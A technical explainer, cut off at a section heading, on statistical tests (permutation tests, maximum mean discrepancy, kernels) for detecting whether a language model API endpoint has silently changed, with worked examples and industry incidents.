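# Statistical tests for whether a language model API still serves the same model

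## What can change behind a language model API, and what an outsider can test

An application programming interface (API) for a language model lets a program send text (the prompt) to a model on another company's computers and receive text (the completion) in return. The customer names a model in each request but has no direct access to it. An endpoint is one model that one provider offers at one address. Some providers trained the model they offer, while others host a model whose weights, the learned numbers that make it up, another company has published. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) audited nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models and sold access to them.

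Developers rely on an endpoint staying the same so that their applications keep working, researchers so that others can repeat their experiments, and regulators so that past assessments still apply. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), none of them has had a practical way to check. Statistical testing partly solves this problem. The tester collects completions from the endpoint and checks whether they differ from a set of reference completions by more than chance would produce.

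### From prompt to token

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens. Given a prompt, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, with higher logits giving higher probabilities. The serving software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the completion ends.

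The temperature, *T*, sets how random the draw is. If token *i* has logit *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature *T* = 1 are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The first token's probability rises to 86.7% at *T* = 0.5 and falls to 50.6% at *T* = 2. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%. At *T* = 0, the software picks that token, which is called greedy decoding.

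Temperature matters to a tester because greedy decoding conceals many small changes. Suppose an update raises the second logit from 1 to 1.5. At temperature zero the output is the same as before, since the first token still leads. At *T* = 1 the second token now turns up 34.8% of the time instead of 24.5%, and enough samples will show it. Gao and colleagues make this objection to audits that decode greedily: such audits check only that the likeliest tokens agree, while many users sample. (Prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place are an exception, and a useful one.)

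Some APIs also return log-probabilities (logprobs), the logarithms of the probabilities at *T* = 1, usually for a few of the most likely tokens. In the example, they are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, with the same spacing as the logits.

### What can change under a fixed name

The provider can replace the weights with a newer version, fine-tune them by training the model on more examples, or prune them by setting some to zero. It can also quantize them, a cheaper change that stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at four, so the quantized copy runs on fewer chips. The rounding slightly changes the logits and therefore the completions.

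Other changes do not alter the weights. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) places several of them in a "system layer" around the model. This layer includes the system prompt (instructions the provider puts ahead of the user's text), the classifiers that filter content, the documents and tools the model can reach, and the rules that route each request to a particular model or server. Providers also sometimes implement decoding settings such as temperature incorrectly, or add a watermark (a bias in the choice of tokens that lets them recognise their output later).

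The inference software and the hardware can also change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists changes in the version of CUDA (Nvidia's software for running computations on its chips), the choice of chip, and compiler optimizations, as well as routing errors that send requests to misconfigured servers. Both papers by Chauvin and colleagues count any of these as a change. That suits a user who cares only about the answers, but an alarm doesn't show what caused the change.

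### Incidents at Anthropic and xAI

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on the company's status page, says that one bug degraded output on "a small percentage" of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September. The company's later postmortem said the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August, as reported in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). This is compatible with the notice, which describes the whole month rather than the worst hour.

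That bug was a routing error related to the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The second was a misconfiguration of servers running on Google's TPU chips. It corrupted output from Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 in late August, and from Sonnet 4 from late August until 2 September. The third was in a compiler for the same chips and affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Claude also runs on Nvidia and Amazon chips, and Anthropic said that each bug "produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates", which is why the complaints didn't suggest a single cause. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load.

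On this account, no one had changed the weights, and the routing error did not affect most requests even at its peak. If each request in the worst hour had an independent 16% chance of being misrouted, a tester who sent ten prompts in that hour would still have had a 17% chance that none of them were misrouted.

Three incidents in 2025 involved changes to the instructions given to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In February, users found a line in its system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking for confirmation. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, in a statement quoted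 in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). In July, Grok produced antisemitic posts, which xAI traced to an update that brought in deprecated instructions and stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

These were changes to a chatbot, and xAI's statements do not describe a change to its developer API. The changes do show how much a few lines of hidden text can change a model's answers, and the limits of relying on a company to publish its prompts. Users caught the February instruction by reading the prompt, which xAI leaves visible. But when xAI quoted the wording it blamed for the July episode, the software developer Simon Willison could not find it in the history of xAI's published prompts.

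A product can also change while the API it uses stays the same. In March and April 2026, three changes made Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, worse for some users: a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and a system prompt instruction to be brief. The API was not affected, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, so a tester probing it would have correctly found no change.

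### What providers disclose

Researchers have worried about unannounced changes since at least 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared versions of ChatGPT from different dates. Others have since cited their comparison as early evidence that endpoints change without notice.

As of August 2026, outsiders still could not tell for certain from public documentation which model an endpoint was serving. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that serve their own models on 29 questions about versioning, changelogs, safety evaluations and related matters. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned model names, and eight keep a public changelog. According to the paper's scorecard, only three document changes in the behaviour of existing versions, though its text also gives the number as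 four. Two publish a table showing which dated version each general name currently stands for. The model behind a general name can change often; DeepSeek's `deepseek-chat` went through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

None of the nine gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request is the one described in its safety evaluation. For instance, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 discusses "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not match them to the dated versions offered in the API, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. Even when a response includes a dated name, the user has to trust the provider that the name is accurate.

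Of seven companies that host other developers' models, only Together AI discloses the quantization of each model. It serves OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format, while Groq does not disclose the precision at which it serves the same weights. Another host, Replicate, labels each version with a content hash, a short code computed from the files, and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall take the practices of Together AI and Replicate as proof that better disclosure is feasible. That seems right, although a user must still trust Replicate to run the version identified by the hash.

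One person assigned the scores, and a co-author then checked the evidence behind them. The scores describe public documents, so a low score is not a sign that a provider has secretly changed anything.

### Three different tasks

The first task is to test whether the endpoint is equal to a reference model. *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the reference model answers prompt *x* with completion *y*, and *Q*(*y* | *x*) is the same probability for the endpoint. Gao and colleagues call the two equal if *P* and *Q* agree on the prompts and completions of the task the user cares about. The tester might get the reference sample, the outputs used as the standard, by running published weights independently.

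A tester can detect change over time with the same mathematics, using an earlier sample from the same endpoint as the reference. This can give a different answer from a comparison with the published weights. An endpoint that has served a four-bit copy of Llama since its launch has not changed, even though it differs from the weights Meta released. The public has no weights for closed models such as GPT and Claude, so the tester has to use an earlier sample or another provider's endpoint. Another provider's endpoint is an imperfect reference because the two can differ even when the underlying model is the same. Microsoft's Azure, for example, applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not.

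Identification means working out which model is answering. The tester compares the API's output with samples from a set of candidate models and picks the closest, but the true model may not be among them. Closely related models are hard to tell apart. When Gao and colleagues estimated the distances between 13 models, those from the same family produced more similar text than those of similar size.

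### The vocabulary of testing

Suppose an endpoint, prompted at temperature 1 to call a coin toss, has long returned "heads" half the time. To check whether it still does, a user sends the prompt 20 times and gets 15 heads. The null hypothesis is that the probability of "heads" is still 0.5. The p-value is 0.041, which is the probability of a result at least this far from the expected ten, in either direction, if the null hypothesis is true, not the probability that the endpoint is unchanged.

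By convention many testers report a change when the p-value falls below 0.05, which in this example means 15 or more heads, or five or fewer. An unchanged endpoint produces such a result 4.1% of the time, and that is the test's false-alarm rate. Power is the probability that the test reports a change when there is one. It has no single value, because it depends on the size of the change:

| Report a change at | False-alarm rate | Power if "heads" is now 70% | Power if "heads" is now 90% |
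|---|---|---|---|
| 13 or more, or 7 or fewer | 26% | 77% | over 99% |
| 14 or more, or 6 or fewer | 12% | 61% | over 99% |
| 15 or more, or 5 or fewer | 4.1% | 42% | 99% |
| 16 or more, or 4 or fewer | 1.2% | 24% | 96% |

A stricter rule gives fewer false alarms but misses more changes. At the usual threshold, the user would miss a shift from 50% to 70% more often than not, so a negative result is weak evidence that the model is unchanged. More samples would raise the test's power to detect a change. In practice, the old rate is also estimated from a sample, so the test has to allow for sampling error in both the old and new rates.

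Plotting power against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve, or ROC AUC, summarizes the test in one number. It equals the probability that a changed endpoint gives a more extreme result than an unchanged one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. For the shift to 70% in the example, the AUC is 0.82, which makes the test look better than its power of 42% does. This matters when comparing papers, because Chauvin and colleagues report mainly AUC in their 2025 paper, while Gao and colleagues report power at a 5% false-alarm rate.

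### Levels of access

Every endpoint allows black-box access, in which the tester sees only the text the model generates. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, but the tester sees only the one token that was sampled. Earlier black-box tests compensated by sending many queries, which makes constant monitoring expensive.

Logprobs give grey-box access. Each is a continuous value, so a single request reveals far more about the model's output distribution than a single token does. The values fluctuate somewhat, however, even between identical requests. On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned logprobs, for 5 to 20 tokens at a time. In 2025 these included all of xAI's available models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and a number of open-weight models.

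At the third level, the tester has the endpoint's text and a local copy of the weights it is supposed to be serving. The tester can then generate a reference sample of any size and use the model's internals to construct prompts whose answers are especially likely to change if the model is altered. Chauvin and colleagues call such methods white-box, though the tester can inspect only the local copy. The approach requires published weights and the hardware to run them. Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion weights, is too large for most users to run.

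Contracts can narrow access further. Cohere's terms of use prohibit benchmarking outright. Abraham and Bucknall found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict competing uses in language that could plausibly cover benchmarking too.

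## Deciding what counts as the same model

An endpoint that no one has altered can give many different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. The simplest check for a change, sending the same prompt every day and comparing the answers, therefore doesn't work. Before choosing a test, the tester has to decide which differences should count as a change.

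### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

Computers round the numbers in a model to a limited precision, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right it gets 1000, because 1004 rounds back to 1000 each time. If it adds the fours first, it gets 1010. A language model computes many long sums for every token. Changing the order of the additions shifts the logits slightly, which can change the chosen token when the top two are almost tied. The rest of the answer can then change too.

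Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of this variation to server load. A server processes requests from many customers in one batch, which grows with traffic. The kernels, small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, often split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, which can change the results. Engineers call software batch-invariant if a request's result does not depend on the rest of the batch, and standard serving software is not. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the usual chip for this work, gives exactly the same result each time. This is evidence against the common explanation that the variation comes from parallel threads finishing in an unpredictable order.

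The lab sent a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical, which is good evidence that batching caused the variation. Load can also change whether an answer is right. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) varied only the load on SGLang, a widely used serving engine, and found that the model's answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

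Hardware has a similar effect. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In bf16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. In fp32, a 32-bit format, the standard deviation was zero. The competition has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by 1 point.

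Live endpoints combine both effects because providers send successive requests to different machines. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the one-letter prompt "x" over two weeks in August 2025, and the logprobs kept fluctuating around their averages.

Providers can remove the effect of load, but this slows inference. SGLang and vLLM, another popular engine, both have deterministic modes, which Xin and colleagues found took 1.6 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. *LLM-42* (2026) describes deterministic inference as largely confined to debugging and verification. Xin and colleagues' own system takes only 4% to 17% longer than normal, so deterministic inference may become more common. Even then, the guarantee of identical output covers only one deployment, and moving to another chip or engine version may change the output.

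For now, testers have to compare distributions of answers instead of single answers, but the distribution can also change with load. If the model answers "Queens" slightly more often at busy hours than at quiet ones, samples from noon and midnight come from different distributions, and a sensitive enough test will report a change.

### Published weights or an earlier snapshot

A tester can run the published weights locally to check whether an endpoint serves the model it advertises. This can expose a fault present since launch, and the tester can generate as many reference answers as the budget allows. But the tester's inference engine and settings may differ from the endpoint's, just as they may between two providers.

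In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) measured how much the engine affects results. They kept the weights, decoding settings and hardware the same, used temperature zero and sent one request at a time to rule out batching. A reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1 scored 78.5% on the school mathematics problems with Hugging Face's transformers library and 61.9% with the Ollama engine, the largest gap in the main experiments. Three other engines, vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, came within 0.3 points of transformers on the same test. Pape and colleagues traced the differences partly to rounding and partly to default settings that some engines apply to the logits. A tester who finds a mismatch with a local copy should therefore try a second engine before blaming the provider.

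Comparing the endpoint with an earlier sample of its own outputs avoids much of this trouble. The provider's engine, hidden instructions and default settings affect both samples, so they cause no difference unless they change. The earlier sample should be large, because the tester can't add to it after the endpoint changes.

For open-weight models, it is useful to compare the endpoint with both a local copy and its own earlier outputs. An endpoint that has never matched the local copy may be quantized or run on a different engine, but if it used to match and no longer does, something has changed.

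### Exact equality, a list of exceptions, or a tolerance

The strictest null hypothesis is exact equality, *P* = *Q*, so any difference in the distribution of answers counts. With enough samples, a test of this hypothesis detects differences that hardly anyone would care about. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great. The model answered yes 87.0% of the time, and 94.8% of the time when they reworded the question slightly and wrote "R.A. Fisher". About 210 answers to each version would be enough to detect that difference with 80% power. They describe such findings as statistically but not operationally significant. The fp32 (32-bit) and fp16 (16-bit) versions of a model also have slightly different distributions, so with enough samples the test would fail an honest host for using fp16.

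A composite null hypothesis deals with this by listing several acceptable ways to serve the model. When Gao and colleagues audited companies that host Llama models, they accepted both the fp32 weights (*P*<sub>1</sub>) and the fp16 weights (*P*<sub>2</sub>):

$$H_0:\quad Q=P_1\ \text{ or }\ Q=P_2$$

They tested the endpoint against each reference separately and rejected the null hypothesis only if both p-values were below the 1% threshold.

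This rule keeps the false-alarm rate at or below *α*. Suppose the endpoint really serves the fp32 weights. A false alarm then requires both p-values to fall below *α*, which can't happen more often than *p*<sub>1</sub> alone doing so:

$$\Pr(p_1<\alpha\ \text{and}\ p_2<\alpha)\ \le\ \Pr(p_1<\alpha)\ \le\ \alpha$$

The same argument with *p*<sub>2</sub> covers an endpoint that serves fp16. The two tests need not be independent. The rule extends to any number of references by rejecting only if the largest p-value is below *α*.

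The combined rule can reduce power. If one test would catch a certain altered model 80% of the time and the other 70%, the combined rule catches it at most 70% of the time, and possibly only 50%. Adding references can lower this further but cannot raise it. Acharyya and colleagues also found a loss of power in their composite test, which compares a question with a set of harmless rewordings and uses the smallest difference, because each extra rewording adds another noisy estimate that may land close to the tested one by chance. *API-TAIL* (2026), by Mei, Tian and colleagues, uses a list of 16 to 19 reference configurations. Two older tests calibrated on that list had no power to detect the change when a different model produced 10% of 200 short answers.

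A tolerance null hypothesis sets a limit in place of a list. It counts the endpoint as unchanged while some distance *D* between the distributions stays at or below a chosen value:

$$H_0:\quad D(P,Q)\le\varepsilon$$

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, apply this to scores, such as the toxicity of each answer, using a test based on betting against the null hypothesis. They choose *ε* by measuring the effect of a change the user already accepts. Changing the sampling settings of Llama 3 8B moved its toxicity scores by a distance of 0.0038, so they used that as a strict limit. For translation they used 0.0072, the effect of adding a few worked examples to the prompt. These values apply only to their distance measure, but the method of choosing them can be used with others. At low values of *ε*, they detected all five versions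 of Llama 3 they had fine-tuned on other tasks, in every run. Detection fell as *ε* rose towards each version's true distance, as expected.

The three hypotheses can give different verdicts on the same data. Take the coin-toss prompt again, and suppose the fp32 weights answer "heads" 50% of the time and the fp16 weights 52%. A tester collects 40,000 answers, enough to estimate the endpoint's rate to within about half a percentage point:

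| Endpoint's rate of "heads" | Exact equality with fp32 | Equal to fp32 or fp16 | Within 3 points of fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No change | No change | No change |
| 51% | Change | Change | No change |
| 52% | Change | No change | No change |
| 56% | Change | Change | Change |

A provider that ran half its machines in fp32 and half in fp16 would produce the 51% rate. Every machine would be acceptable, but the blend would match neither reference. A tester who wants to allow blends has to add them to the list or use a tolerance.

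### Testing the endpoint against itself

Before trusting any alarm, the tester should compare the endpoint with itself. Acharyya and colleagues ran this control with their Fisher question. Richter and colleagues generated two sets of answers from the same model with different random seeds, and their exact test raised false alarms less than 5% of the time. On a live endpoint, the samples should also come from different hours so that the comparison includes changes in load.

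Suppose the tester collects one sample at 3 a.m. and another at 3 p.m. on each of 20 days, and runs the planned test on each day's pair at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce one alarm on average, and four or more only 1.6% of the time. If four or more occur, the next step is to compare two samples collected alternately within the same hour. Repeated alarms in these same-hour comparisons suggest a fault in the test. If only the day-and-night comparisons raise alarms, the likely cause is load or routing.

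One remedy is to spread both the reference sample and the new sample over the whole day, on the same schedule. A permutation test should then reshuffle whole hours, because answers from the same hour share a load and are not independent. Another remedy is to base the threshold on the endpoint's history. Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only when their statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms.

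Either remedy can hide a real change. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a provider might switch to a lighter model when traffic peaks, and a tester who dismissed every daily pattern as noise would miss it. The size of the difference can help distinguish such a switch from the effects of batching, because batching mostly affects near-ties, while a smaller model would probably also change the answers to prompts where one answer used to be clearly the most likely.

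If a test raises alarms at every provider, including the model's own developer, the fault is usually in the reference or the tester's software. In *API-TAIL*, the developer's endpoint for a Qwen model failed 27% of audits that used short answers until the list of acceptable configurations included settings that penalize repetition.

Alarms at one provider are more convincing if the developer's own endpoint raises none. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared endpoints serving Kimi K2 with their own earlier output in November 2025. Nearly every check of the host DeepInfra raised an alarm, while checks of the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, raised none. The monitoring method was the same for both, so it is unlikely to have caused the alarms. But an endpoint that raises an alarm at nearly every check is probably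 unstable all the time, so the alarms are little help in working out when anyone changed it.

### Which differences deserve an alarm

Chauvin and colleagues take the strict view that providers should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs, because such changes can make research harder to reproduce and applications less reliable. The results on engines and hardware support this view, since choices that providers rarely mention can change benchmark scores by several points.

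Richter and colleagues think an exact test may be too sensitive for some purposes. For example, a company that keeps fine-tuning its own model expects the output to change and wants to hear only about drastic shifts in other behaviour. Gao and colleagues' data also suggest that a difference in distribution is a poor guide to a difference in quality. Across pairs of endpoints, the distance between output distributions explained only 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores on a coding benchmark. Some pairs had very different distributions but almost equal accuracy, often because both endpoints failed nearly every problem.

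The two views conflict less than they seem to, because one is mainly about what a provider should disclose and the other about what should make a customer act. A provider could announce every change of engine, and a customer could still set an alarm only for a drop in translation quality. That customer could miss other changes, because a score covers only the behaviour it measures. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test could miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger.

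For most developers, it makes sense to run a cheap exact test continuously, log its alarms, and use a tolerance test on their own task to decide whether to act. Researchers who need to reproduce individual answers should treat every confirmed change as relevant, because even a small shift in the logits can change an answer.

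## Comparing two samples of text with maximum mean discrepancy

A tester can compare an endpoint with a reference on the coin-toss prompt by counting how often each answer appears, but counting fails for longer answers. A 50-token completion from Llama 3's vocabulary can take more than 10<sup>255</sup> forms, so two samples of a few hundred completions may have none in common even if the same model generated both.

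Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two samples by how similar their completions are, without needing exact matches. If completions resemble others from their own sample more than those from the other sample, the two samples probably come from different distributions. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues developed the method for many kinds of data in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2012) and applied it to neuroscience, gene activity and database matching. Gao and colleagues adapted it to language model APIs.

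### Building the statistic

The tester first fixes a set of prompts, a maximum length and the decoding settings, which must be the same for the reference and the endpoint. The tester then picks a prompt at random, sends it and records the prompt with its completion. Repeating this *N* times for each gives two samples of prompt-completion pairs.

Next the tester chooses a kernel, a function *k*(*y*, *y*′) that scores the similarity of two completions. Every valid kernel corresponds to a list of numerical features, *φ*(*y*), and the score is the dot product of the two lists. For a single prompt, the squared MMD is the squared distance between the average features of the two distributions:

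$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[\phi(y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[\phi(y)]\,\big\|^2$$

Expanding the square gives three averages of the kernel, so the tester never has to write out the features:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\;y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within the reference sample and within the endpoint sample, and the third is twice the average similarity between the two samples. Gao and colleagues leave "squared" out of the name, but the distances they report are on the squared scale.

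When a test uses several prompts, the tester sets the similarity of two prompt-response pairs to zero unless they share a prompt. Otherwise, the large differences between responses to different prompts would hide the small differences between models.

To estimate the MMD from samples *r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r<sub>N</sub>* (reference) and *e*<sub>1</sub>, …, *e<sub>N</sub>* (endpoint), the tester replaces each expectation with an average:

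$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(r_i,r_j)+\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(e_i,e_j)-\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}k(r_i,e_j)$$

The first two sums leave out the diagonal terms (*i* = *j*), which compare a completion with itself. Under a kernel that counts matches, these terms always have the highest possible similarity, and they appear only in the within-sample averages, so including them would bias the estimate upwards. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) describes both this biased estimate and the unbiased one. The unbiased estimate is correct on average but can be negative, although a true squared distance cannot.

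### Three kernels

The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two completions have the same token, after padding the shorter one. Its features record which token stands at each position, so its MMD depends only on how often each token *v* appears at each position *i*:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2_{\text{Hamming}}(P,Q)=\sum_{i}\sum_{v}\big(P(y_i=v)-Q(y_i=v)\big)^2$$

The Hamming MMD can be zero even when two models answer differently. Suppose the reference answers "red apple" half the time and "green pear" half the time, while the endpoint answers "red pear" or "green apple" equally often. The two never give the same answer, but the Hamming MMD is zero because each word is as common at each position in the endpoint's answers as in the reference's.

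For every possible run of tokens, the all-substrings kernel multiplies the number of times the run occurs in one completion by the number of times it occurs in the other, then adds up the products. Unlike the Hamming kernel, it counts a shared phrase even if the phrase starts at a different position in each completion, but it is much slower to compute.

The one-hot kernel is 1 if two completions are identical and 0 otherwise. With this kernel, the squared MMD is the sum of (*P*(*y*) − *Q*(*y*))² over all possible completions *y*.

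The all-substrings and one-hot kernels are universal, so the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are equal, and with enough samples these kernels will detect any difference. This guarantee is of little use in small samples. If a tester collects ten long completions per prompt and no two are identical, the one-hot similarity between every pair is zero. The statistic is then zero however the tester divides the completions, so the test cannot detect a change. The Hamming kernel can still detect that a token has become slightly more common at the fifth position. It loses information about how tokens combine but finds many more partial matches, which helps if a change to the model shifts token frequencies at many positions.

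Gretton and colleagues show that no kernel can guarantee power at a fixed sample size, and their construction is easy to adapt to APIs. Suppose a provider stores 10,000 genuine answers to a prompt and replies with one of them at random. A tester who sends the prompt 100 times has a 61% chance of never getting the same stored answer twice, and in that case the sample has the same distribution as one from the real model.

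Exact matching works well when there are few possible answers. *AgentProv* (2026) audits models by which tool they choose, and its kernel is 1 if two responses come from the same prompt template and fall into the same category of choice. Matches are common in such data, so the test keeps the universal guarantee with little loss of power.

### Energy distance

Statisticians often use a close relative of MMD called energy distance, which replaces the similarity *k* with a distance *ρ*:

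$$D_E(P,Q)=2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\;y'\sim Q}[\rho(y,y')]-\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[\rho(y,y')]-\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[\rho(y,y')]$$

The energy distance is large when completions from different samples lie further apart than completions from the same sample. In *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2012) proved that the energy distance is twice the squared MMD if the kernel *k* generates the distance *ρ* through *ρ*(*y*, *y*′) = *k*(*y*, *y*) + *k*(*y*′, *y*′) − 2*k*(*y*, *y*′).

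For the Hamming kernel, this *ρ* is twice the number of positions at which two completions differ. If the distance is just the number of differing positions, the energy distance therefore equals the squared MMD. A tester can use software for either method to run the other, and the choice of distance matters as much as the choice of kernel.

### An example by hand

A tester asks for a fruit and its colour, and each completion has two tokens. The reference gives "red apple", "red apple" and "red cherry". The endpoint gives "green apple", "green pear" and "green grape". The Hamming kernel gives these similarities, with the diagonal left out:

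| | red apple | red apple | red cherry | green apple | green pear | green grape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **red apple** | – | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **red apple** | 2 | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **red cherry** | 1 | 1 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **green apple** | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 |
| **green pear** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |
| **green grape** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | – |

The three pairs within the reference have similarities 2, 1 and 1, an average of 4/3. The three pairs within the endpoint's sample average 1. Of the nine pairs between the samples, two have similarity 1 and the rest 0, an average of 2/9. The statistic is

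$$\frac{4}{3}+1-2\times\frac{2}{9}=\frac{17}{9}\approx 1.89$$

(Dividing the kernel by the number of positions, as some implementations do, would halve this number without affecting the test.)

To judge whether 1.89 is large, the tester uses a permutation test. If both sides serve the same model, the labels "reference" and "endpoint" are arbitrary, and any three of the six completions were equally likely to end up in the reference sample. There are 20 ways to choose three from six, and the tester computes the statistic for each:

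| Statistic | Number of splits | Which splits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.89 | 2 | The original split, and the same split with the labels swapped |
| 0.78 | 2 | "Red cherry" and "green apple" change places, with either labelling |
| −0.33 | 16 | All others |

The 20 values average exactly zero, as an unbiased estimate should when there is no difference. The p-value is the share of splits with a statistic at least as large as the original, which is 2/20, or 0.10.

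Every answer from the endpoint has switched from red fruit to green, and the original split has the highest statistic possible for these data. But when the samples are the same size, swapping their labels gives the same statistic, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/20, or 0.1. A test with three completions per side therefore cannot reach the 0.05 threshold. With four per side, it could, because there are then 70 splits and the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029.

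The one-hot kernel does worse on the same data. The only exact match is between the two copies of "red apple", and eight of the 20 splits keep them together, so the p-value is 0.40.

Including the diagonal would change the three values in the table to 2.44, 1.56 and 0.67, making them all positive without changing their order or the p-value. The order and p-value stay the same for any kernel when the two samples are the same size, so in that case the choice between the biased and unbiased estimates affects the estimated distance but not the permutation test.

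### P-values for larger samples

With 250 completions per side there are about 10<sup>149</sup> splits, so the tester tries a random selection. The tester computes the similarities once, reshuffles the labels *B* times and counts the number of times, *b*, that the reshuffled statistic is at least as large as the original. The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

The ones added to *b* and *B* count the original arrangement. If nothing has changed, the original statistic is equally likely to take any rank among the *B* + 1 values, so the probability that at most *b* of the others reach it is (*b* + 1)/(*B* + 1). Many programs instead report *b*/*B* as an estimate of the p-value. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this usually raises the false-alarm rate above the chosen level. With 100 reshuffles, a tester who reports a change whenever *b*/*B* is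 0.01 or less has a false-alarm rate of 2/101, about twice the intended 1%.

The error is small in a single test at the 5% level with 1,000 reshuffles, but it becomes serious when a tester runs many tests. An hourly check makes 8,760 tests in a year. If each uses 1,000 reshuffles, about nine will give *b* = 0 by chance, and the uncorrected formula gives these a p-value of exactly zero, which is significant at any threshold. The corrected p-value cannot go below 1/1,001, so a tester who wants a stricter threshold needs more reshuffles.

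A tester who can run the reference model locally can instead use simulation to measure directly how large the MMD gets when both samples come from the same model. The tester draws two fresh samples from the reference, computes the MMD between them and repeats this, say, 1,000 times. These values apply to every endpoint tested with the same prompts and sample size. Simulation takes many reference completions, so it is rarely possible when the reference is an old sample of a closed model. Gao and colleagues used simulation for their main results and found the same trends with permutation.

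The reshuffling has to match how the tester collected the data. If the tester drew prompts at random, they can shuffle labels across all the prompt-completion pairs. If they took exactly ten completions for every prompt, they should exchange labels only between completions of the same prompt, because only those are interchangeable under the null hypothesis.

### How well the test detects known changes

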